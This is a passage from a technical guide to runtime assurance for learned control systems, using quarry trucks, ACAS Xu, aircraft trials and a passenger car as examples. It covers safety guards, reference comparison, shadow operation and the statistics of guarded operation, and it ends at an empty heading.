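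Many filters rest on a control barrier function, a formula h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. Hobbs and colleagues give the condition that every command must meet, which we can write as

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The symbol x stands for the state, here the truck's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and u is the command. The rate at which the state would change without a command is f(x), and g(x) is the effect of the command on that rate. The gradient ∇h(x) is the sensitivity of the margin to each part of the state, so the whole first term is the rate at which the margin is growing or shrinking. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. Under this condition, the margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only more slowly as it runs out, and it cannot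 shrink further once it reaches zero. In each period, the filter finds the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the condition.

In the quarry, leaving out the braking delay to keep the algebra short, the margin is h = d − v²/(2a). If u is the truck's acceleration and α(h) is k times h, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(kh/v − 1).

With k set to 1 per second, a truck at 8 m/s may hold its speed until the margin falls to 8 m, which is 18.7 m from the obstacle. It must then slow down, gently at first, and brake at the full 3 m/s² if the margin reaches zero. If the designer raises k to 4, the filter does not intervene until the margin is only 2 m, and the truck then brakes harder.

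Full braking always satisfies this condition while the margin is positive, so the filter always has an acceptable command available. Finding a function with that property is much harder for a complicated machine. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) lists three open difficulties: machines whose commands are limited and affect the margin only indirectly, disturbances such as wind, and the need for a new function whenever the machine's behaviour changes. For a truck that only has to stop, switching is easier to verify, and a filter would mainly reduce strain on the brakes and the load.

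### Handing control back

After a guard intervenes, a person or the system must decide when to return control to the planner. Hobbs and colleagues call a guard unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger condition ends, and latched if it keeps control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS is latched, so it keeps flying the recovery until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

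An unlatched guard can switch rapidly between braking and handing control back to the planner, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the guard brakes a truck for a parked loader, and the truck's brakes are slightly better than the guard assumes. The truck slows faster than predicted, a small margin opens up, and the guard hands control back after a fraction of a second. The planner has still not recognized the loader, so it accelerates and the guard brakes again. Chatter wears out brakes, can shift a load of rock, and leaves the driver of a following vehicle unable to predict what the truck will do next.

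Chatter can also make a system unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that switching too often between two controllers can produce growing oscillations even if each controller is stable by itself. Its remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the baseline controller must stay in control so that the machine can settle. A quarry guard might stop the truck completely and release it only after the scanner has shown a clear road for five seconds (an invented figure). If the same truck stops twice at the same place, a person should look at it before it moves again.

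Filtering is supposed to avoid the problem because its corrections vary smoothly, and Hobbs and colleagues write that it eliminates chatter. The 2026 paper on safe regions, however, lists chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters. In practice, smooth corrections probably depend on a good model and a fast enough computer, so a designer should test for oscillation whichever method they choose.

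### Runtime assurance as a standard

Engineers call all these designs runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, the drone standard that Adelard adapted for its guard design, covers them. ASTM (2021) presents the second edition as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual practice of proving a function trustworthy before it flies.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues described the design in *ASTM F3269* while that edition of the standard was still in preparation. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor watches for misbehaviour, and a switch selects either the complex function (in our terms, the learned component) or a recovery function. The monitor may use unassured data only if the input manager has first checked it for consistency.

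Every part of the guard needs the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. If a planner's mistake could kill somebody, the braking program that guards it has to meet the most demanding level, even though the planner meets none. Engineers still have to do the assurance work, but on a component small enough for them to finish it.

The second rule is that wherever the learned component is meant to operate, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the developer must build it or prohibit operation there. The quarry trucks would break this rule if they reversed up to the crusher with only a forward-facing scanner. The supplier could fit a second scanner at the back, or the manager could leave reversing to a human driver.

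In one example in the standard, a guard intervenes if a small aircraft's learning autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can still disengage the autopilot or take the controls. In another example, from the German Aerospace Center, a guard ends a cargo drone's flight if it crosses a virtual fence, before it can reach a populated area. Ending the flight this way would be unacceptable over a town, so the safety argument is valid only because the drone flies over empty land.

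### Trials on aircraft

Darren Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace put a guard around a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). A comparable network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers.

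The guard estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in three conventional ways: from GPS, from a program that looks for painted lines in camera images, and from measured accelerations. It uses whichever estimate is most reliable at the time. If it predicts that the aircraft will stray too far from the centreline, it commands the aircraft to slow down or halt. The three estimates are not fully independent, because the guard uses the camera estimate to reset the GPS position and starts the accelerometer estimate from the better of the other two. An error caused by a dirty lens could therefore spread to all three.

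To provoke errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The guard intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. Collins Aerospace says the demonstration was based on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, but Cofer does not state whether these runs used a real aircraft or a simulation. The runs show that the guard can catch a severe fault planted by its designers, but not how it would handle an unexpected one.

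*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration of collision avoidance with two aircraft, a test aircraft and an intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way round the intruder. The guard predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed whether each plan kept them far enough apart, and selected one of the plans. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

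Researchers who analysed this network with a verification tool found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, so it needed a guard. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023), which describes a Boeing planner demonstrated live in Washington State in 2021, likewise concludes that a relatively high number of failures made a monitor necessary. Cofer's presentation shows that the design works in chosen encounters, but it gives no counts of interventions or false alarms, so it does not establish how reliable the design is.

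The most detailed recent results come from the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the learned component and tried to break the limits, so the flights were a demanding test, but only of the guard.

Their guard continuously blends two commands. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then gives the backup manoeuvre a weight

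λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)),

and gives the pilot the remaining 1 − λ. Far from any limit λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit it reaches 1 and the guard has complete control. The constant β sets how late and how sharply the guard takes over.

In one test, the guard kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above that range and then dive below it. In another, the pilot repeatedly flew toward a virtual fence, and the guard turned the jet to fly along it. The guard completed all 14 tests.

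The flights also exposed weaknesses. When the pilot pulled hard, the measured load exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the guard's model. The guard began to act a long way above the altitude floor, and near the floor the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the guard. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the guard more authority, but preferred to leave more with the pilot.

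The Air Force has also prepared to fly a learned autopilot behind a guard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation behind another. The guard would prevent collisions, and a human safety pilot would be ready to take over. The plan allows only daytime flights, requires every scenario to be simulated beforehand, and calls for the pilots to end the test if conditions differ from those expected.

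### The Mercedes-Benz CLA

The same basic design has reached passenger cars. NVIDIA supplies its DRIVE AV software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and describes it as an end-to-end AI system that does the core driving, with a "parallel classical safety stack". End-to-end means that learned models handle the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions. The classical stack is meant to add redundancy and keep the car within defined safety limits.

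The system offers point-to-point driving in cities, but it is level 2 driver assistance, so a human driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible for the car. The driver is therefore a second guard. If the CLA had a good safety record, it would be hard to tell how much the learned models, the classical software and the driver had each contributed to it.

NVIDIA's announcements do not give the rule for when the classical software overrides the learned models, or how many times it has done so. Without the rule, an outsider cannot work out the recoverable region the way we did for the quarry truck. It is also unclear how much the two systems share. NVIDIA writes that the classical stack provides redundancy across sensing, planning and execution, which would be valuable if it means a mistake in the learned system's perception cannot mislead both.

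Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-testing programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025, when it tested 49 models. The award covers the whole car, including crash protection and functions such as automatic emergency braking. It is good evidence that the car is safe by the standards of its class, but little evidence of how well the guard contains the learned driver.

The certificates are similarly specific. The testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity engineering process. NVIDIA also states that its operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to the strictest level of ISO 26262. The most relevant evidence is TÜV Rheinland's assessment of DRIVE AV itself against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems, which NVIDIA says it completed successfully. This assessment supports confidence in how the system was engineered, but an assessor would still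 want figures for missed hazards and unnecessary interventions.

NVIDIA describes the same pairing in the new Mercedes S-Class as "L4-ready". Level 4 cars drive themselves within a defined operating domain without human supervision. If a manufacturer moved to Level 4, the classical software would have to handle whatever an attentive driver now catches.

### The cost of caution

A guard that always assumes worst-case conditions can remove much of the benefit of a learned component. Suppose the quarry's guard always assumes a wet downhill road, and the trucks have 20 m of clear view on a winding stretch. The guard would limit them to 5.9 m/s, although they could safely travel at the full 8 m/s on dry, level ground. However good the planner was, a kilometre would take 168 s instead of 125 s (all figures are invented).

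The designers of Auto GCAS took this problem so seriously that they ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. They also gave pilots a setting with smaller safety margins for low-level flying.

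For machines that cannot safely stop, Hobbs and colleagues suggest other safe states, such as an aircraft loitering in a circle or a spacecraft waiting in an orbit. Even a good recovery action may be wrong at certain moments, so Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling.

A guard disrupts the vehicle's work less if it can slow the vehicle instead of always stopping it. Cofer's taxiing system can slow the aircraft, which shortens its stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A quarry guard could do the same when the scanner detects something uncertain 25 m away. At 4 m/s on dry, level ground, a truck needs only 4.3 m to stop, so it could approach slowly and brake fully only if what looked like dust turned out to be a rock.

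Designers can also provide several recovery actions. A related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft considers nine manoeuvres, and a guard with such a choice can wait to intervene until only one would still work. Choosing an action is difficult when two dangers require different responses. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and also to cross a virtual fence, and if the guard avoids the ground first, the aircraft may cross the fence. Somebody has to set the priorities in advance and verify the logic that applies them.

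More capable recovery actions are harder to verify, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that engineers need not verify the baseline controller in advance. In each period, the baseline controller proposes a complete sequence of commands that ends in a safe state. A verified checker simulates the sequence, and the system stores it if it passes. If a later proposal fails, the system follows the last stored sequence instead. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

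A quarry truck with this design could steer into a lay-by instead of stopping in front of a water tanker. The checker would need data on where the lay-by was, whether it was empty, and how a loaded truck steers on wet gravel. Verifying the checker would take much more work than verifying the rule for stopping, and an error in any of that data could make it approve a dangerous route.

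## Checking the learned component against a trusted reference

The quarry's guard checks whether a command would leave a truck enough room to stop, not whether the command is sensible. A planner that crawls along an empty road or takes a long detour to the crusher would never trigger the brakes. To judge decisions like these, engineers need a reference whose output they can compare with the planner's.

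The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It looks up its decisions in a very large table, which researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce in far less memory. Engineers can compare the networks with every entry in the table and so measure their agreement exactly, which is rarely possible for a learned component.

### The ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu steers an aircraft away from another one, called the intruder. Its horizontal logic chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no action, or a left or right turn at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven inputs to that choice:

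- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The designers calculated the table with a Markov decision process, a model of how each action affects the probabilities of what happens next. They assigned a very high penalty to collisions and a low one to unnecessary alerts, and an algorithm computed the expected penalty for every advisory in every state. In flight, ACAS Xu finds the entry nearest to the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

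The full table needed hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores change smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but the remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still take up more than 2 GB. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II*, published in December 2020, describes the system's algorithms, which gives the logic official standing and makes the table a natural reference for anything meant to replace it.

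### Training networks on the table

Julian and colleagues trained one network, with about 600,000 adjustable numbers, to take the seven inputs and produce the five scores. The network takes up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. Each state in the table served as a training example, with its scores as the correct answers. The network only had to reproduce this finite list, so the aim was to memorize all of it, and there was no need to hold back data to check how it handled unfamiliar cases, as developers normally do.

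A small error in the network's cost estimates can make it choose the wrong advisory, because the two best advisories have similar costs in many states. When Julian and colleagues trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network matched only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. They then increased the penalty for overestimating the cost of the best advisory or underestimating the cost of any other, since those errors can change the choice. This raised the figure to 90–94%. The network's preferred advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of all states.

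The single network was slower than looking up the table. The solution, described in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), was to divide the table into parts and train a small network on each. Most later researchers have studied the version with 45 networks of about 53 kB each, or 2.4 MB in total.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these 45 networks with the table. The networks matched the table in 92–99% of states where its output was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where its output was a turn.

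A high overall agreement rate can hide frequent disagreement in the states that need action. Suppose that 95% of states need no action, and that a network matches the table in 98% of those and 60% of the rest. Its overall agreement is 96%, barely better than the 95% that a program would score by always answering "clear of conflict". An assessor should therefore ask for separate figures for the states that need action.

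Some of the mismatch may also have arisen because the designers revised the table after the networks were trained. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used contain nearly 450 million states in total, compared with 120 million in the earlier work, and *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) mentions prototype networks trained on an early version of the table. If so, the networks may have learned the old table well but would still be poor substitutes for the new one. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the version of the reference is reported with it.

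### The hybrid design

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, keep the networks but use part of the table wherever they cannot prove that the two match. The design works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, with edges at the values listed in the table.
2. For each box, they note which advisories the table gives.
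3. A verification tool works out every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the box. The box passes if all of them are among the table's.
4. Every box that fails, or that the tools cannot settle, goes into a "safety net", which stores the table's entries for it.
5. In flight, a conventional program checks whether the current inputs lie in a stored box. If they do, it uses the table's entry, and otherwise it uses the network.

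In the third step, the engineers first run DeepPoly, a fast tool that calculates a range of outputs. This range may be wider than the true one, so the result either proves a match or is inconclusive. The engineers then run slower, exact tools on the remaining boxes. Unlike a Simplex guard, the hybrid design fixes before take-off where the network may be used.

The first study simplified the problem by fixing the speeds of both aircraft and considering only encounters in which they had already lost vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from a research institute in Toulouse, gives the results for four sets of networks. The tools took five days to prove a match in 84% of the boxes for the original networks, and 17 hours to prove a match in 94% for the best alternative.

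When both speeds could vary, the number of boxes rose to 36.8 million. The tools proved a match in 93.4% of them for the best set of networks after 29 days of computing, and in 92.9% for another set after three days. The calculation would have taken more than a year for the original networks, so how engineers train a network can determine whether verifying it is practical.

The design saves a great deal of memory on the reduced problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the smaller of two versions needed 122 MB for its networks and 162 kB for the safety net, together about 3% of the 4 GB that the full table requires. But the safety net grows quickly with the number of inputs. Of the 36.8 million boxes, about 2.4 million remained unproved for the best networks. If the system stores each box as two corners, with five four-byte numbers per corner, those unproved boxes take up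 97 MB. Boniol and colleagues, drawing on a later thesis, put the hybrid at 65 MB or more for each of the five 944 MB tables.

Later work on the same design used two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. One advises turns and the other advises climbs and descents. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* uses exhaustive checking instead of proofs about boxes, and its safety net stores the right answer for every entry the networks get wrong.

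| System | Average agreement of the networks | Networks | Safety net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the safety net included, both systems match their tables at every entry. Real aircraft are usually between entries, where the software rounds the inputs to the nearest one, and the guarantee does not establish that the rounded answer is good. The boxes used by Damour and colleagues cover the space between entries, but the match is looser, because a box that contains two of the table's advisories passes if the network gives either. The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real one. A full-scale version for turns would have more than 20,000 times as many states for each network.

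In this design, even a very bad network is acceptable because the safety net corrects all its errors, though the safety net must be larger to do so. The safety argument depends on the table, and better training only saves memory. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* explains how such an argument could meet the draft aviation standard for learned components.

The tables can also be compressed without a network. Boniol and colleagues did this with binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that store repeated parts only once. The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table and give exactly the table's advisory at every entry. If the goal is only to repeat the table's advisories, the diagrams are a better solution than a network with a safety net. However, they keep only the winning advisory and not the scores, which ACAS Xu needs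 when there are several intruders at once.

### When the reference is wrong

The other reason to keep a network is that it might perform better than the table. Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters with each. The probability of a near collision was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with their first network, a reduction of 18%, and the network also issued fewer alerts. They suggest that the network benefits from responding smoothly to its inputs, whereas the table jumps from one entry to the next. The encounters concentrated on near misses, so the advantage may not hold in ordinary traffic. But at least some of the network's disagreements with the table were probably improvements, and a score based on agreement would count them all as errors.

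Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, looked for errors in the reference itself. They studied a development version of the table for airliners, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and worked out when following a given advisory could not lead to one.

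An instruction to climb is safe if, at every later time t,

|r − r_v·t| > 500 ft or h_t − h > 100 ft.

Here r is the initial horizontal distance, r_v the speed at which that distance shrinks, h the intruder's initial height above the aircraft, and h_t the height the aircraft has gained on the intruder by time t. The condition requires the aircraft to be well above the intruder whenever the two are close horizontally. For an instruction not to climb, the intruder must be well above the aircraft instead, so the second part becomes h − h_t > 100 ft. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove that aircraft obeying such conditions avoid near collisions, then checked the table's advice against those conditions at about 649 billion points.

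In one of their examples, the intruder is 4,000 feet away, 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second. The aircraft is climbing at the same rate, and the horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second. If the pilot kept climbing, the two would reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart, and the aircraft would then pass about 1,000 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining another 155 feet, and the intruder descends to 89 feet above the aircraft's starting height. They meet after 22 seconds with only about 67 feet between them vertically, a near collision that would not have happened if the pilot had kept climbing.

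The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then began to improve. Overall, with a three-second pilot response, the table's advice failed the test at 2.3% of the points even though a safer advisory existed. That percentage overstates the danger because the analysis assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while the real system can change its advice every second and often would. The analysis also covers only straight flight and a 2015 version of the table, so it is not evidence of faults in the current version.

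A network trained to reproduce that table would learn to give "do not climb" in the same encounter, and the hybrid design would guarantee that output. A component that agrees with the reference shares its faults as well as its merits, so engineers have to assure the reference by other means before they compare anything with it.

### Shadow operation

Before the pilot begins, the manager could compare the planner with the people who drive the trucks now, since the quarry has no table of correct answers. In shadow operation, the planner calculates commands from live data but sends them only to a log, while a driver keeps control of the truck. The manager can therefore find the planner's more obvious mistakes without the risk that a bad command causes a collision.

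The log has to contain both sets of commands, the sensor data, the truck's speed and position, and the versions of the software and the site map, so that somebody can reconstruct the scene months later. Engineers also have to decide what counts as a disagreement, since no planner will press the pedal exactly as a driver does. They might count a speed difference of more than 1 m/s that lasts for half a second, or passing an obstacle on a different side. It is best to fix the rule before looking at the results, because it is easy to find a threshold afterwards that makes the planner look good.

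Drivers make mistakes too, so they can't serve as the trusted reference. The manager therefore also needs to compare the planner with something conventionally assured, and can use the stopping rule for this. Suppose there is 10 m of clear road ahead, the driver slows to 5 m/s and the planner proposes 7 m/s. A truck needs 11 m to stop from 7 m/s, so the planner's proposal is indisputably wrong.

At 100 obstacles a day, a 30-day trial would produce 3,000 encounters. An invented log might look like this:

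| Planner compared with driver | Encounters | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, both within the stopping rule | 2,745 | Review a random sample |
| Agree, both too fast for the stopping rule | 15 | Correct the planner and retrain the drivers |
| Planner slower | 120 | Review for unnecessary delay and abrupt braking |
| Planner passes on a different side | 30 | Review every case |
| Planner faster, within the stopping rule | 70 | Review every case |
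| Planner faster, too fast for the stopping rule | 20 | Correct the planner |

The overall agreement of 92% is the least useful number in the log. The 15 encounters in which the planner and the driver were both too fast would have counted in the planner's favour if the driver had been the only reference. The 20 encounters in the last row are the most urgent. Engineers should check whether they share a cause, such as one bend in the road, before treating them as 20 separate faults.

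Most of the other disagreements need human judgement. Reviewers could replay each scene with both plans shown but not labelled, since people may favour the plan they expect to be right. They should be able to decide that one plan was better, that both were acceptable, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If two reviewers working separately often disagree, the site probably has no clear rule for that situation and needs one. Where reviewers prefer the planner's choice, developers should not train the planner to copy the driver.

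### What would have happened next

Shadow operation shows what the planner would have commanded at a particular moment, but not what would have happened if the truck had followed that command, because the driver was steering and everyone nearby reacted to the path the truck actually took.

In an encounter simulated by Julian and colleagues, the table and the network both call for a left turn, but the network does so slightly sooner. The aircraft that follows the network passes in front of the intruder. The one that follows the table turns too late, tries to reverse its turn and nearly collides with the intruder. If the network had been running in shadow while the table was in control, the log would have contained a brief disagreement followed by agreement on a left turn. An engineer could easily have dismissed the difference as trivial, even though it determined whether the aircraft nearly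 collided.

The log also doesn't show how small errors would accumulate if the planner were driving. If the planner tends to steer one degree too far to the left, a truck under its control at 8 m/s would move 1.4 m sideways in ten seconds. In shadow operation the driver keeps the truck in the middle of the road, so the planner starts from a good position at every step and the log records only a one-degree error. It contains no evidence of whether the planner would correct itself once the truck was 1.4 m off course.

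ACAS Xu has a further complication because one of its inputs is the previous advisory. Engineers who run a network in shadow must feed it either the advisory that the table issued or the one that the network would have issued. If they use the table's advisory, they test the network on a history that it did not create. If they use the network's own advisory, they combine advisories that were never issued with the positions of aircraft that never followed them.

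Simulation can fill part of the gap. Engineers can take a logged disagreement, hand control to the simulated planner at that moment and see where the truck goes, although the answer depends on how realistically the other vehicles respond. For ACAS Xu, some researchers have analysed whole encounters mathematically. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that such an analysis verified the safety of networks for two open-source systems. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the early ACAS Xu networks were unsafe. The findings do not conflict, because the networks are different, but a developer could not have predicted either result from agreement figures alone.

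### Where the reference has no answer

The ACAS Xu networks are an unusually favourable case because they only had to reproduce the table. Engineers more often adopt a learned component because it can do something that conventional software cannot. The manager can use the quarry's stopping rule to establish that the planner was going too fast, but not to decide which side of a parked loader the truck should pass, or whether the shape ahead is a rock or dust. If the site had a conventional program that could answer those questions reliably, it would not need the planner, so the manager has no reference in the cases where one is most needed.

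ACAS Xu meets this limit when there are several intruders. According to *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, the original policy considers only one intruder. The paper proposes training a better policy for encounters with multiple aircraft instead of compressing the old table. The existing system can still produce an answer by combining the table's scores for each intruder, but the designers calculated those scores as if each intruder were alone. If the new policy disagreed with the combined answer, engineers couldn't tell from the table whether the new policy had made a mistake or the improvement its developers wanted.

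A component that agrees with the reference on simple cases may still do poorly on difficult ones. Boniol and colleagues' networks did far worse in states that required a turn than in states that did not, even though both kinds of state came from the same table.

Engineers who do not know the right answer may still know some of its properties, and checking those is one partial remedy. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that can prove such properties of the ACAS Xu networks, for instance that they advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. In the quarry, engineers could require that adding an obstacle to the road never makes the planner go faster, and test this on thousands of recorded scenes without knowing the ideal speed for any of them.

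Properties cover only part of a component's behaviour, and people can get them wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties from the Reluplex work against the ACAS Xu tables and found that four failed on at least one table. Either the tables have faults or the properties do not quite describe what a safe system should do. Boniol and colleagues do not settle whether to treat the tables or the properties as correct, and someone who knows about flying would have to examine each counterexample to decide.

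Another remedy is to label logged data using what engineers learn later. From 40 m away, nobody may be able to tell whether a shape is dust or rock, but a few seconds later the dust has drifted off or the truck has reached the rock. Engineers can then go back and label the earlier moment correctly, even though no reference could have done so at the time. This works for facts about the scene, such as what an object was or how fast it was moving, but not for the results of a manoeuvre that nobody carried out. It also works better where trucks often go, since drivers who avoid a soft verge never find out whether it would have supported the truck.

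Human reviewers can deal with the remaining disagreements, but they should also check a random sample of the agreements, because a mistake that the planner and the driver share won't show up as a disagreement. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles without a death works here too. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 agreements, they can be 95% confident that the rate of mistakes is below about 1%. The invented log has 2,760 agreements, so it could still contain about 27 shared mistakes. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize a mistake when they see one. If they work from the same incomplete hazard analysis as the planner's developers, they may overlook the same kneeling worker. The manager should therefore include some of the site's repair staff among the reviewers.

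## What a record of guarded operation proves

Suppose the shadow trial goes well, the pilot begins, and after a year the manager has to report on it. Each truck has driven for 3,000 hours, or 15,000 hours for the fleet, and none has hit anything. The guard has braked 55 times, and engineers blame the planner for 15 of those stops. (All the quarry figures in this section are invented or calculated from invented ones.)

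The lack of accidents is evidence only about the planner and the guard working together. To learn about either one separately, the manager has to examine the interventions.

*Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002) distinguishes black-box records from clear-box ones. Its example is a protection system with two channels, separately built devices that can each shut down an industrial plant. A black-box record shows only whether the plant shut down each time it should have. A clear-box record also shows whether each channel worked, so an assessor can count how often one made up for a failure of the other. The quarry's log is less informative than this clear-box record because the guard has to save the truck only when the planner makes a mistake, so most hours of driving add nothing to what the manager knows about the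 guard.

### Judging the interventions

A trigger is an occasion when the planner's command would leave the truck unable to stop in time, so the guard has to act. Engineers can sort the cases as follows.

| Verdict | What happened | Evidence about the planner | Evidence about the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | The planner caused a trigger and the guard braked in time | It made a dangerous mistake | It worked |
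| False | The guard braked although the truck had enough room | Usually none | It is too sensitive, or its scanner misread the scene |
| Missed | The planner caused a trigger and the guard did not brake in time | It made a dangerous mistake | It failed |

Missed cases are the hardest to find, because the guard's log doesn't contain them and most do no harm. A truck may come too close to a parked loader at full speed and then happen to turn away. Engineers have to look for such cases in other data, for example by checking how fast each truck was going near the surveyed positions of parked machines.

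A failure is masked if something else prevents it from having a visible effect. The guard masks the planner's mistakes, but the log records its interventions. A careful planner can mask a fault in the guard completely. For example, if a bent bracket blocks the left edge of the guard's scanner, but the planner has never driven at anything on that side, the record will show no sign of the fault.

Judging an intervention also means working out what would have happened without it. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulation studies that run the same scenario with and without a monitor. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale with simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of the robot and its control software every few steps, then restarted from each saved state and tried different responses. Small disturbances can change the outcome, so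 they repeated each restart at least four times, and up to 16 in borderline cases.

The results depended heavily on which responses were available. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a moment from which carrying on had a reasonable chance of success. When the robot could also perform a fixed recovery manoeuvre, the number rose to 34. An alarm can correctly predict a failure and still be useless if it comes too late for any available recovery action. For the quarry, a reviewer should record separately whether the planner broke the stopping rule and whether a collision would have followed, since the planner might have steered around the obstacle.

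### The arithmetic for the quarry

The mishap rate is the trigger rate multiplied by the probability that the guard misses a trigger. If the planner causes one trigger per 1,000 hours and the guard misses 1 in 1,000, there will be one mishap per million hours. An annex to ISO 21448 splits the problem the same way. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that an assessor can separately estimate the frequency of a triggering condition and the probability of failure under that condition, each with its own confidence level.

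The manager can bound the trigger rate fairly quickly. By the same reasoning as in the RAND calculation, the manager needs about 3,000 hours without a trigger to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. The fleet drives that many hours in about ten weeks. To have a good chance of passing this test, the planner must have an actual trigger rate considerably lower than the claimed one. With 15 triggers in 15,000 hours, the manager can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5 per 1,000 hours.

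Bounding the guard's miss rate takes much longer. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 trigger in 1,000, the manager needs about 3,000 successful interventions without a miss. At one trigger per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 3 million hours, or 200 years for this fleet. After 15 successes out of 15, the manager can be 95% confident only that the guard misses fewer than 18% of triggers.

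Multiplying the two upper limits gives a mishap rate of at most one per 3,600 hours. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the manager can be at least 90% confident in the result. Ignoring the interventions and using only the 15,000 hours without a mishap would give a limit of one per 5,000 hours with 95% confidence, so splitting the problem makes the answer slightly worse. Splitting also doesn't shorten the test for one mishap per million hours, which takes 3 million hours without a mishap either way. It helps only if evidence about the guard can be gathered faster than through ordinary driving.

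Testing the guard takes longer with a better planner, because the planner triggers it less often. If the planner caused one trigger per 10,000 hours, 3,000 interventions would take 30 million hours. The manager could then accept a guard that misses 1 trigger in 100. Demonstrating that rate would take only 300 successful interventions, but collecting them would still take 3 million hours. Retraining the planner may also change which mistakes remain, and so change the guard's miss rate.

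### Testing the guard with injected faults

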